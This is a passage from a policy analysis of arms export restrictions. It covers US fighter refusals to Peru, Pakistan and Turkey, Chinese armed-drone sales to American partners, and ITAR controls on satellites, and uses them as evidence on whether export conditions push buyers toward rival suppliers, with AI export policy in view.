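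This is an unusually clear case of a refusal causing a buyer to switch suppliers. Peru asked for the American F-5 and, when it couldn't get it, paid more for a French aircraft. A lower price can't explain the choice, although Time's *Latin America* reported that France was offering generous credit. The CIA analysts also cited Latin American officers' growing desire to show some independence from the United States, and the historian François Le Roy makes a similar point in *Mirages over the Andes*. An air force with that motive might have bought some French aircraft even if the F-5 had been available.

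The refusal did delay the spread of supersonic fighters, which no Latin American country except Cuba had until 1968, five years after Kennedy's first refusal. But restraint then broke down quickly. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela all bought Mirages after Peru did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Arms Transfers to Latin America*, a 1997 briefing for Congress. Britain had held back from selling Peru Canberra bombers at American request, but France got the money instead. The CIA analysts expected that the British, having lost out by cooperating, would compete for such orders in future.

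Selling Peru the F-5 might not have prevented an arms race. Washington's sale of Skyhawks to Argentina had already prompted requests from Chile and Peru, and Senator Frank Church blamed it for the chain of purchases that ended with the Mirages. If Washington had sold Peru F-5s in 1965, Chile would presumably have wanted them too. The fair comparison is between a region with F-5s, over which Washington would have had some control by supplying spare parts, and a region with faster French jets, over which it had almost none.

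The American restrictions were easing by then. In the early 1970s the United States would sell F-5s to Latin America for cash but not on credit, because Congress had restricted American financing of advanced weapons for poorer countries. President Richard Nixon waived the credit restriction in 1973. Brazil bought 42 F-5s on credit and Chile bought 18 for cash. Brazil already had French Mirages, so buying from France hadn't kept it from buying its next aircraft from the United States.

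A military government took power in Peru in October 1968, and the United States suspended arms sales to it in May 1969, according to *The Search for Independence*. Nixon's 1973 waiver covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela but not Peru. In *Telegram 3670 From the Embassy in Peru the Department of State*, the US embassy in Lima attributed Peru's exclusion to the suspension and predicted that Peruvians would ask why their old rival Chile could have the aircraft and they could not. Peru bought Soviet T-55 tanks in 1973 and Soviet Su-22 fighter-bombers in 1976.

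American officials partly blamed themselves for the tanks. The US State Department's *Telegram 16696 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Peru*, sent in January 1974, instructed the ambassador to concede that American restrictions had frustrated Peru's earlier attempts to buy from the United States. Peru's reasons for buying the Su-22s were more mixed. The State Department's *Telegram 249900 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Peru* records an October 1976 meeting at which Peru's foreign minister, José de la Puente, told American officials that Peru had approached four suppliers about three years earlier. He said the Americans had shown little interest, the French and British had asked too much, and the Soviet Union had offered very advanced aircraft at "bargain-basement prices". An American official replied that Washington was not refusing to sell aircraft but could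 not beat Moscow's offer.

De la Puente wanted American credit, so he had reason to stress American neglect. A few weeks earlier, the US ambassador had advised Washington to offer Peru credit to forestall any claim that it had been forced to buy from the Soviet Union. This is evidence that officials expected buyers to blame American restrictions, whether or not the restrictions were the real cause. By de la Puente's own account, price would have favoured the Soviet aircraft whatever Washington's policy was.

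Peru returned to the United States for fighters only in April 2026, when it chose the F-16 in a planned purchase of 24. It had bought MiG-29s from Belarus in 1996, and *F-16 Cleared To Be Peru’s Next Fighter* (Newdick, 2025) describes an ageing fleet that still included French Mirages and American A-37 attack aircraft. The Watch attributes Peru's reluctance to buy Russian again to sanctions and to Russia's difficulty in supplying weapons during the war in Ukraine. American pressure also played a part. When Peru's caretaker president, José María Balcázar, refused to authorise the signing, the US ambassador threatened to use "every available tool" against anyone negotiating in bad faith, according to The Aviationist's *Peru Selects F-16 Block 70 Fighters Amid Political Crisis* (2026). IntelliNews' *How America bought Peru's air force over its president's head* puts the cost of the first twelve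 aircraft at $1.54 billion before support and weapons. Air forces replace fighters so rarely that a supplier that loses a customer may wait decades for another chance to sell.

### Pakistan

In September 1965 the United States stopped supplying arms to Pakistan and India because they had gone to war with each other. The embargo hurt Pakistan more because its forces relied much more heavily on American equipment. Within about a year, China began sending tanks and F-6 fighters, its version of the Soviet MiG-19, to Pakistan. Pakistan also ordered Mirages from France in 1967, the same year as Peru.

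The Chinese weapons were poor replacements. The MiG-19 had entered Soviet service a decade earlier, and the Stimson Center describes China's exports to Pakistan throughout the Cold War as mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Only the Soviet Union sold weapons as sophisticated as America's. Pakistan bought very little from it even when American supplies had stopped, because it was hard for an American partner to switch sides during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was also arming India.

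American supplies grew again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Pakistan received 40 F-16s in the 1980s. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid and arms sales to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. President George H. W. Bush did not certify this in October 1990, and the resulting cut-off stopped the delivery of 28 more F-16s that Pakistan was already paying for. Pakistan never received them under that contract.

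The Pressler Amendment was formally a condition, since Pakistan could have kept its supply by giving up the bomb. But Pakistan's leaders thought they needed the bomb to survive against India and were never likely to give it up. For a buyer in that position, a condition works much like a refusal. Pakistan had also already made payments when the supply was cut off, so it learned that even a signed contract with an American company might not get it an aircraft.

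After 1990, Pakistan and China jointly developed the JF-17, a light fighter that entered Pakistani service in 2007. China's industry was improving quickly, so its aircraft were no longer the second-rate substitutes they had been in 1965. Pakistan has since bought the more capable J-10C from China. China has supplied more than 40 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports since the 1960s, according to the Stimson brief, and SIPRI's data show a share of 81 per cent for 2020–24. Pakistan's total arms imports have also surged in recent years, according to the Center for International Policy's *Arms Without Leverage*.

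Pakistan nonetheless kept its F-16s. When the United States needed its help in Afghanistan again after the attacks of September 2001, it lifted its restrictions and sold Pakistan new ones, which began to arrive in 2010. The Stimson brief describes the F-16 as both a useful aircraft and a source of national pride, and says that Pakistan made real but narrow concessions to keep it supplied. So Pakistan diversified rather than switching outright. But placing four fifths of its orders in China is still a large shift, and someone who looked only at whether Pakistan still flew F-16s would miss it.

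The American cut-offs probably sped up a shift toward Chinese arms that Pakistan would have made more slowly without them. Chinese deliveries rose noticeably during the suspensions, which suggests that the suspensions mattered. But China and Pakistan are both rivals of India and would have had reason to cooperate anyway. The United States has also grown closer to India, and Chinese equipment has improved. These factors would also have moved Pakistan toward China, and their effects can't be separated from those of the cut-offs in a single case.

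### Turkey

Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974 with American weapons, and Congress imposed an arms embargo on it in February 1975. Turkey, a NATO member, had armed forces built around American equipment, and the Stimson Center describes the shortages that followed as severe. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, although Turkish troops were still occupying northern Cyprus.

When Turkey couldn't buy from the United States, it overwhelmingly bought from other NATO countries, according to the Stimson brief. It didn't turn to the Soviet Union for major weapons. It also began investing in its own arms industry and continued after the embargo ended, eventually cutting the foreign share of its equipment from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. Turkey is now a major arms exporter. The embargo can't explain all of that growth over more than four decades, but it gave Turkey an early reason to start. A study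 of imports would miss this effect, because Turkey partly replaced American weapons with its own and then began selling weapons to other countries.

Turkey's purchase of Russian S-400 air defence missiles came much later and had a different cause. Turkey chose a Chinese system in 2013, dropped it in 2015 and signed a contract with Russia in 2017. The American alternative was the Patriot missile, but Turkey and the United States had argued over its price and over how much of the technology and production Turkey would get. Turkey's leaders were also improving relations with Moscow after a failed coup in 2016. The case is weak evidence about safety conditions because the Patriot dispute was not about a safeguard on how Turkey would use the missiles.

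Russia delivered the first S-400s to Turkey in July 2019. The same month, Washington removed Turkey from the programme for the F-35, an American stealth fighter that Turkey had helped to make and planned to buy. American officials feared that the S-400's radar, operating near the F-35, could collect information on how to detect it. In December 2020 the United States added sanctions under a 2017 law that penalises large purchases from Russia's arms industry. The F-35 refusal came after Turkey's purchase from Russia, an order that is easy to reverse when listing buyers who turned to Russia after losing American arms.

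Although Turkey's purchase of the S-400 was the most dramatic purchase of Russian arms by any NATO member, it went back to NATO suppliers for its next two fighter deals. It threatened to replace the F-35 with Russian Su-35s but did not buy them. According to the Stimson brief, many observers took the threat for a bargaining tactic, and so far they have been right. Turkey held back from activating the S-400s and pressed for more F-16s, which the State Department approved in January 2024. In October 2025, it agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain.

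The dispute may now be close to ending. In July 2026 Donald Trump said that the United States would lift the 2020 sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s so that Washington could legally sell it F-35s (Holland and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026) reports that American law requires official certification that Turkey no longer has the missiles, and that one option under discussion is to transfer them to a third country with Moscow's consent. Turkish defence officials were more cautious, saying on 3 December that talks on lifting the sanctions and on the F-35 would continue (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*). This implies that the sanctions Trump had said in July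 he would lift were still in force.

If Turkey does give up the missiles, the United States will have reversed a purchase from a rival by withholding the F-35, which Turkey wanted more. The reversal will have taken more than seven years and depended on Turkey being unable to buy a close substitute for the F-35.

### What makes it costly to leave

The Stimson Center explains such differences with five factors from *Arms Transfers and Dependence*, a 1988 book by Christian Catrina:

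1. Threat: how likely the buyer thinks it is to need its weapons.
2. Self-sufficiency: how much it can make at home, or could soon start to make.
3. Existing diversification: how many suppliers it already has.
4. Alternative sellers: whether others make the product and will sell it, and whether the buyer has the money, the political freedom and the technical ability to change.
5. Parts and training: whether it can maintain its weapons, and fit new ones in with them, without the original supplier.

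A buyer that faces a serious threat, makes little at home, has one supplier, can find no other and depends on that supplier for parts should find it very costly to leave. Set against the three cases, the factors look roughly like this:

| Factor | Peru, 1967 | Pakistan, 1990 | Turkey, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Moderate: old rivalries with neighbours | Severe: India | Moderate: Syria, Greece |
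| Self-sufficiency | Very low | Low | High for many weapons, low for fighters |
| Existing diversification | American and British jets | American, Chinese and French arms | Mostly NATO suppliers |
| Alternative sellers | France, willing and quick | China, willing but behind | Russia willing; no stealth fighter as well suited |
| Need for American parts and training | Low for a new type of jet | High for F-16s, lower elsewhere | Very high |

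Parts and training best explain the pattern. Peru had no American supersonic fighters, so it would have had to learn a new aircraft whether it bought the Mirage or the F-5. Turkey was the largest foreign operator of the F-16 and had built factories and repair shops around it, so even a European replacement would have required it to reorganise its maintenance. Pakistan was in between. It kept the American aircraft that depended on American parts and bought most other things from China. De la Puente made the same point in 1976 when he told American officials that spare parts were the one area where they had the upper hand.

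The number of alternative sellers matters almost as much, and other governments' policies can change it. Peru had a choice because France would not join the American restriction. Turkey has often had less choice because its allies have tended to restrict sales at the same time as the United States. For instance, several EU countries suspended arms transfers to Turkey after its 2019 operation against Kurdish groups in northern Syria.

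Pakistan was in the most danger of the three and moved furthest toward a rival supplier, although Catrina's reasoning implies that a threatened buyer should stay loyal because it can't risk a break with its supplier. Danger probably has opposite effects before and after a cut-off. While the supplier is still delivering, a threatened buyer will put up with a good deal to keep the weapons coming. Once deliveries stop, it can't wait for the politics to improve and takes what it can get. Rounds's fighter data fit this pattern, since threatened buyers with unreliable suppliers accounted for many of the changes of source. If this explanation is right, threat should make a buyer more willing to accept a condition, which leaves the supply open, and quicker to leave after a refusal.

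The table is a weak test of the list, though, because five factors with no rule for weighing them can explain almost any outcome once it is known. Johnson's mixed results on dependence are also a reason to doubt that one set of weights would fit every purchase.

### Narrow conditions and broad suspensions

The Stimson Center concludes that a broad suspension such as an embargo may leave a buyer no choice but to find another supplier, while "tailored conditions or narrow suspensions" are less likely to make switching worthwhile. This is the brief's most important claim for AI exports, because most proposals there are for conditions. The claim is plausible, since accepting an inspection is usually easier for a buyer than replacing everything it has.

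But the claim comes more from this reasoning about costs than from the two case studies. Neither study follows a buyer that accepted or rejected a modest condition on an otherwise available product. The closest example is the Pressler Amendment, which set a condition Pakistan would not meet. Turkey's history doesn't fit the claim neatly either. Turkey bought Russian missiles when restrictions were partial and terms were disputed, but it made no comparable purchase from Moscow under the general embargo of 1975. The Cold War is the obvious reason for the difference, so the two episodes can't isolate the effect of a restriction's breadth.

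Peru is a more direct problem because Washington refused only advanced combat aircraft, leaving other American arms on sale, and Peru still turned to France and bought the aircraft there. The loss to American suppliers seems to have been narrow too, since Peru was still interested in American A-37s in 1973. A narrow restriction may therefore do more to limit how much business moves to other suppliers than to reduce the chance that one of them provides the restricted item. That is reassuring for a government worried about market share, but much less so for one that restricted the item because it was dangerous.

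Two cases couldn't show how often buyers switch suppliers, even if both had had the same outcome. If half of all buyers under suspension would leave for a rival, two picked at random would still both stay a quarter of the time. Stimson's cases also weren't random. Both countries had long relationships with Washington and large stocks of American equipment, which make leaving harder, so the cases probably understate how readily a newer customer would switch.

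The brief is open about its limits. Elias Yousif wrote it from published sources and a few interviews. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, funded it in partnership with the Open Society Policy Center. These funders may welcome a finding that restrictions do little harm, just as a chipmaker would welcome the opposite finding. The brief does succeed in its more modest aim of showing that "someone else will sell it" is an assumption that needs checking for each buyer and product.

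### Whether the new supplier was less careful

The United States refused in order to keep supersonic fighters, and the competition they would start, out of South America. France was less careful on that point, because it was willing to sell what the United States and, for a time, Britain would not. But France was not a reckless supplier in general. It was a democracy and an American ally, and there is no sign that it guarded its weapons against theft or resale any worse than the United States did. A supplier's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to how careful it will be about a particular harm.

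The Soviet Union was a clearer case of a less careful supplier. According to de la Puente, it offered Peru more sophisticated aircraft than Peru had requested, and the American officials he met objected that Peru could use the Su-22 to attack its neighbours, whose existing aircraft could not match it. If the earlier American restrictions helped push Peru to buy from Moscow, they contributed to the regional imbalance they were meant to prevent. Price and the military government's politics probably influenced Peru's decision more than the restrictions did.

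In the 1960s, China's weapons were weak enough that switching to them may have reduced what Pakistan could do in a war. By the early 1990s, China was supplying missile technology serious enough for Washington to impose sanctions on organisations in both countries. It is not clear that the 1990 American cut-off led to this. China had also helped Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s, while American F-16s were arriving, so continued American sales had not kept Pakistan away from China's most dangerous exports.

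In 1967, CIA analysts thought the United States would have less influence over Latin American officers, and less chance of preventing an arms race, if it were no longer the main supplier. The Stimson brief questions how much such influence is worth and why Russia or China should expect arms sales to bring them more obedience than the United States has gotten. Peru's case partly supports that doubt. Washington was a leading supplier and lender there and threatened to cut aid, but it still could not stop the purchase of twelve aircraft. A rival that takes over as supplier may find such a customer just as hard to control.

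A buyer who keeps both suppliers can create a different danger by giving each supplier possible access to the other's technology. The United States objected to having F-35s and S-400s in the same country for this reason. The Stimson brief mentions secret Chinese and Pakistani efforts to reverse-engineer American equipment, which would have been impossible if Pakistan had stopped buying American arms altogether. In these cases the harm came from diversification, and selling more American weapons with fewer conditions would have made it worse.

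## Armed drones and Chinese sales to American partners

Pakistan and Turkey each had a large fleet of American aircraft to maintain, which made switching suppliers expensive. Most governments that wanted armed drones in the 2010s had never owned any, so they did not face that expense. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that can circle over an area for hours, fire missiles and return to base. The best-known models were the Predator and the Reaper, both made by the American company General Atomics. The United States would sell armed versions to almost no other country, and China sold its own models to several American partners.

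### The missile rules

In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 members, which apply common guidelines through their own laws. The strictest guidelines are for Category I, which includes complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and may approve them only on "rare occasions". They may never export factories for making Category I systems. Drones with a range of at least 300 km but a payload under 500 kg fall into Category II, where members have more freedom to approve a sale.

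The Missile Technology Control Regime grouped drones with missiles in 1987. At the time, as Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* explains, drones were mainly one-way targets for testing missiles or short-range surveillance craft. A Reaper, however, is much more like an aircraft than a missile.

The guidelines also require a member to get the buyer's binding promise not to pass on a Category I drone, or copies of it, without consent before exporting it. The regime therefore combines a general refusal with conditions for the few buyers who are approved.

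China is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It says that the drones it exports fall just below Category I. The payloads listed in *Saudi Arabia*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, fit that claim. They are 345 kg for the CH-4B and 480 kg for the Wing Loong II, the two main Chinese models discussed here. A full member could have sold both without breaking the presumption of denial. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name China as an exporter of Category I drones.

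Washington applied the rules strictly. It supplied armed drones to Britain in 2007 and exported them only to France between 2011 and 2019. A 2015 policy on further sales required buyers, among other things, to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. In August 2015 the State Department wrote to Representative Duncan Hunter that it could not send Predators or Reapers to Jordan because of the regime, and that it had not given any other partner in the Middle East access to the armed models, as The Washington Times (2015) reported.

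### Five partners

Jordan's case is the clearest. In October 2014 Washington denied General Atomics a licence to market the Predator XP there, according to UAS Vision's *No Predators for Jordan*. The missile rules can't fully explain the denial. The XP is an export version with a reduced payload that complies with those rules and can't carry weapons, according to Times Aerospace's *Middle East addicted to Game of Drones*, and the United Arab Emirates had already agreed to buy it. Jordan was then bombing Islamic State alongside American forces. By May 2015, Representative Hunter was warning President Barack Obama that a Chinese team was in Jordan to discuss an urgent sale (War News Updates' *After Being Refused By the U.S. Jordan Seeks Missile-Firing Drones From China* (2015)). Hunter had a reason to press the point, since his district included General Atomics' home city, but Jordan did acquire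 six Chinese CH-4Bs in 2016, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list kept by a British group critical of drone warfare.

Iraq received four to eight CH-4s in early 2015. It had failed to complete a deal for Predators, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. That wording leaves open whether Washington refused, took too long or asked too much.

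The Emirates bought unarmed drones from the United States and turned to China for the armed ones that Washington would not sell. They ordered the unarmed Predator XP in 2013 for $197 million. They also acquired at least ten Chinese drones, five or more of each of two Wing Loong models, according to RUSI. Jack Watling, a RUSI analyst, said in CNBC's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019) that the Chinese purchases began after the United States refused to sell armed drones.

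Saudi Arabia had different motives. RUSI dates the kingdom's first purchase of Chinese drones to 2014 and lists two CH-4s, which may have been unarmed, and five Wing Loong IIs. It attributes the purchases mainly to prestige and to the kingdom's plan for its own arms industry, and it does not describe any American refusal to sell. China also gave Saudi Arabia a licence to build up to 300 drones. The United States could not have matched that offer with the Reaper, because the missile regime bans exports of factories for Category I systems such as the Reaper.

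Satellite images showed that Egypt had Wing Loongs by 2016. There appears to be no public record of the United States specifically refusing to sell Egypt armed drones, although its general policy would have applied. Egypt was buying French and Russian fighters at about the same time, so it may well have added a Chinese supplier even without the American restrictions.

Of the five buyers, only Jordan has a documented request, refusal and Chinese purchase in that order. Requiring that sequence is probably too strict, because a government that expects a refusal may not ask. Rumley, a former Pentagon adviser, writes in *How the Trump Administration Can Limit China's Arms Exports* (2025) that Washington withheld armed drones from Arab partners "despite repeated requests". But counting all five as buyers lost to a refusal would overstate the evidence for the backfire claim. They were singled out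 because they bought Chinese drones, so the count leaves out partners that waited. Kuwait, in the same region and under the same American policy, signed for its first armed drones only in 2023, from Turkey.

### What China's entry changed

The best statistical evidence comes from *Who's prone to drone?* by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022). They built a dataset of which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them from 1994 to 2019. They tested whether security threats such as terrorism, the desire for status, and being a democracy helped explain these outcomes, and allowed the effect of democracy to differ before and after China began exporting armed drones.

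From 1994 to 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in how likely they were to pursue or obtain armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. The study attributes the change to a supply shock, in which a new seller made drones easier to get, and much more so for non-democracies. Countries that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, which fits RUSI's account of Saudi Arabia.

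The Al Majalla essay, by the same authors, gives the underlying counts. Eighteen countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and eleven of them bought from China. Nine of those eleven were non-democracies when they first acquired them. According to the essay, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years, but a summary by DroneXL (2020) gives the figure as four times, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

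The comparison with the earlier period is also weaker than it sounds. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and three countries are too few to show much about what kind of country tends to obtain them. The results for countries that were trying to get drones may be firmer, since a country can try for years without succeeding. After 2011, civil wars and Islamic State also gave several non-democracies new reasons to want armed drones, and the study's measures of security threats may not fully capture those reasons.

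More importantly for the backfire claim, the study estimates the effect of Chinese supply, not of American restraint. China could have had the same effect on who obtained drones even if Washington had been selling too, because many of China's customers would have failed any American human rights test. The researchers do think American restraint mattered, but they also expected that American sales would speed up the overall spread of armed drones. A government that wants fewer armed drones in the world can therefore lose sales to China and still be better off than if it had competed for them.

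### How good the substitute was

Judging by their specifications, the Chinese drones were good enough. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025) notes that the Wing Loong II looks like the Predator but flies faster and carries more. Chinese weapons also tend to be cheaper, arrive sooner and come with fewer limits on use.

Chinese drones often disappointed in service. Iraq's CH-4s carried out more than 260 strikes against Islamic State in their first few years, according to the Iraqi air force, so they were useful when it mattered most. But they later broke down, and by August 2019 only one of the more than ten that Iraq had acquired was fully fit for missions, according to an American inspector general's report that Binnie (2019) covered for the defence publisher Janes. They last flew that September, and in May 2021 Iraq was still waiting for parts from China (Binnie 2021). Iraq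 may be partly to blame, since its Russian attack jets were also out of action for lack of money and parts.

Jordan advertised all six of its CH-4B drones for sale in June 2019. An officer told FlightGlobal that the air force was restructuring and wanted aircraft it could sustain more easily. Osborne reported in *Jordan Puts Chinese UAVs Up for Sale* that Jordan was unhappy with their performance. Saudi Arabia's Chinese drones couldn't exchange data with its American and European jets or its Western command system, so they had to operate largely on their own. RUSI found little evidence that the Saudi air force used its Wing Loongs regularly over Yemen.

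Bassiri Tabrizi and Bronk concluded in *Armed Drones in the Middle East* that armed drones had changed how a country used air power only in Iran, Turkey and the Emirates. Of the five partners, then, only the Emirates got drones from China that changed how they fought.

*Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* (Einhorn, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that the Emirates used their Chinese drones in Libya's civil war and that Egypt used its Chinese drones against rebels in Sinai. Bassiri Tabrizi and Bronk call China a "no-questions-asked exporter". Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, has presented this as a selling point, saying that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". The United States can stop sending parts and ammunition to a buyer that breaks its terms. China evidently could have done so too, given what happened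 in Iraq, although the parts there were late rather than deliberately withheld.

The evidence that buyers resold Chinese drones is poor. Libya's foreign minister told the UN Security Council, in a letter made public in April 2020, that the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar had got Wing Loongs from Jordan. Janes pointed out that Jordan was not known to have any. Some press reports said that Jordan's CH-4s went to a Libyan militia, but later reports said the drones were still for sale.

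### Whether buyers came back

The United States loosened its drone export policy in steps. In April 2018 Donald Trump's administration replaced the 2015 policy and asked the other members of the missile regime to relax the rules for slower drones. They did not agree, so in July 2020 the administration announced that the United States would treat certain Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km per hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. This followed years of lobbying by American manufacturers (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). President Joe Biden kept the change and in January 2025 allowed more flexibility for Category I exports, though still not for factories. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone sales as it reviews sales of fighter jets (Gordon 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone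 exports*).

American sales barely rose after the old presumption of denial ended in 2020, which suggests that the presumption was not what had kept buyers away. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them (about 45), China 26 per cent (about 18) and the United States 8 per cent (about 6).

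Turkey's success suggests that American partners were not choosing only between Washington and Beijing. Turkey, a member of NATO and the missile regime, quickly delivers the Bayraktar TB2, a lighter drone that became famous in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. By Drone Wars UK's count, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. China's exports of large drones then fell, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Within a few years, Turkey had taken much of the market that China had supposedly gained from American restraint.

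Price probably explains a good part of this. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million each. Germany ordered eight American MQ-9Bs, a newer variant of the Reaper, for €1.9 billion, or nearly €240 million each. The MQ-9B is a much larger aircraft and the two packages differ, but at that price few governments can have chosen the TB2 because of the missile regime.

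Trump's first administration offered Reapers to the Emirates in 2020, but the deal fell through, partly because of the Emirates' growing security ties with China. Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 Reapers in the spring of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). Either its Chinese drones hadn't satisfied it, or it had always wanted both American and Chinese ones. Iraq went back to China even though its CH-4s had been grounded, and photographs from January 2026 show the larger CH-5 at an Iraqi air base. Egypt reportedly signed for ten more Chinese drones in December 2025. Elsewhere in the Gulf, Washington approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025.

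The drone sales are an imperfect test of whether refused buyers return, because looser American rules did not always lead to a sale. The Emirates wanted Reapers and didn't get them. But Iraq's second purchase suggests that a first sale can lead to another even when the product fails, as critics of strict AI export rules argue about Huawei.

### A lost sale or a poor test of conditions

In The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021), Justin Bronk of RUSI summed up the case against the American policy: "Countries that wanted armed drones only had one choice: China". The drone record supports three of the four links in the backfire claim better than most arms cases do. Refusal was a burden on Jordan, which was at war. China had a substitute, and Jordan bought it within two years, soon enough that the refusal very likely played a part. The Chinese seller also asked for fewer promises about how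 the drones would be used.

The remaining step in the argument, that switching led to a less safe result, is much weaker. Suppose that all five partners switched because of American refusals, which is the assumption most favourable to the critics. In that case, the refusals did not stop any of them from getting armed drones, and reduced harm only if the Chinese drones did less harm than American ones sold without conditions would have done in the same hands. That is likely for Jordan and Saudi Arabia, because they hardly used theirs. Iraq's drones stopped flying after a few years, but by then they had helped fight Islamic State, and Predators might have done that better and for longer. The Emirates are the hardest case for the American policy. They might have fought differently in Libya with Reapers sold under conditions, but the critics have to show that they would have done so with Reapers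 sold without conditions, and there is no obvious reason to think so.

The answer is no worse for Washington if the harm is the one the missile regime was created to prevent. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear whether any country has tried to turn drones into cruise missiles, and two RAND reports played down the risk. The American rule may therefore have reduced American sales while preventing little, which is a good argument against the rule but doesn't show that it made the world more dangerous.

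Drone sales also mainly show what happens when a supplier refuses to sell a product that others can already make well enough. They provide little evidence about what happens when a supplier offers a better product with conditions attached. The few buyers who faced American conditions accepted them. France bought armed Reapers even though it at one point needed American permission to deploy them. But France is a close ally that was never likely to buy from China, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how Jordan or the Emirates would respond to such conditions.

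Several advocates of more American sales also wanted conditions. CNAS (2017) recommended selling armed drones to close partners that agreed to principles for their proper use, and the Stimson Center argued that any sale to Jordan and the Emirates would need conditions. After Washington loosened its policy in 2025, Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, welcomed the change but called for "robust safeguards", in part to keep American technology from rivals.

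In 2015, American lawmakers proposed lending Jordan Predator drones on terms that would have given the US Air Force an effective veto over their use, according to Ammon News' *Lawmakers Push White House to Lend Drones to Jordan*. Jordanian officials declined to comment. There is no public sign that the Obama administration made the offer, so nobody knows whether Jordan would have preferred a Predator under those terms to a Chinese drone without a veto.

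## Communications satellites under American munitions rules

In the 2000s, a European company could usually buy American satellite parts if it accepted American control over where it sold the finished satellite. Satellites are therefore a better test of the effect of conditions than armed drones, which the United States mostly refused to sell. For satellites going to China, however, the condition amounted to a refusal, and much of the dispute over the satellite case comes from confusing that refusal with the conditions on other sales.

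### How satellites became munitions

The United States has two main systems of export control. The State Department controls exports of weapons on its Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department applies lighter rules to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Commercial communications satellites were mostly under the State Department from 1976 until the Clinton administration moved them to Commerce in 1996.

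In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded while launching a satellite built by Loral, an American company. Insurers wanted outside confirmation of the cause, so engineers from Loral, Hughes and other companies reviewed China's investigation without an American licence. China's space rockets are closely related to its long-range missiles, so advice about one could improve the other. According to *China*, a Congressional Research Service history (Kan, 2003), Loral denied telling China how to fix the rocket but later agreed to pay $20 million in a civil settlement. By the end of 2002, China had reported 27 successful launches in a row.

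In 1998, Congress responded to a leak about launching satellites by ordering commercial satellites back onto the Munitions List from March 1999. But *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which Commerce's satellite licences had never covered.

The new rule, the State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999), covered every satellite and every part specifically designed or modified for one. Exporters needed approval to share technical data, even with an insurer. For launches by countries outside NATO and a list of other allies, they also had to notify the Pentagon of every meeting with the foreign parties and pay for its monitors. In *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009), Chao told Congress that even a simple bolt now counted as a munition, which the law's drafters had not intended.

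The American rules also applied to foreign satellites that contained listed American parts. A French company that used even one such part needed the US government's permission to sell the satellite to another country. No other country controlled re-exports of foreign satellites this way, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

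### Why a manufacturer would avoid parts it could buy

*Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Commerce, surveyed 202 American space companies and found that the State Department had denied only about 1 per cent of their licence applications between 2003 and 2006. For allied countries the rate was at most a third of 1 per cent. But a manufacturer could have good reasons to avoid American parts even if it expected to get every licence.

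One problem with the munitions rules was delay. A satellite project needed American approval at several stages, including technical talks with the customer, insurance and shipment to the launch site. Agreements to provide technical help took more than three months on average. Some foreign customers learned they would have to wait six months longer than expected, according to BIS's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014).

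Uncertainty made this worse. American suppliers often could not tell which rules applied to their products. One company told BIS that it had turned down a sale of magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it couldn't be sure they were free of export controls. A European designer also has to choose parts before knowing every country that will want the satellite, and an American licence for one customer doesn't guarantee a licence for the next.

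Then there was the reach of the rule. A part worth a few thousand dollars could give Washington a veto over a satellite worth $200 million. Let s be the extra cost of replacing every listed American part, q the chance that the American rule loses the manufacturer the sale, and L the loss if that happens. Replacing the parts pays if:

s < q × L

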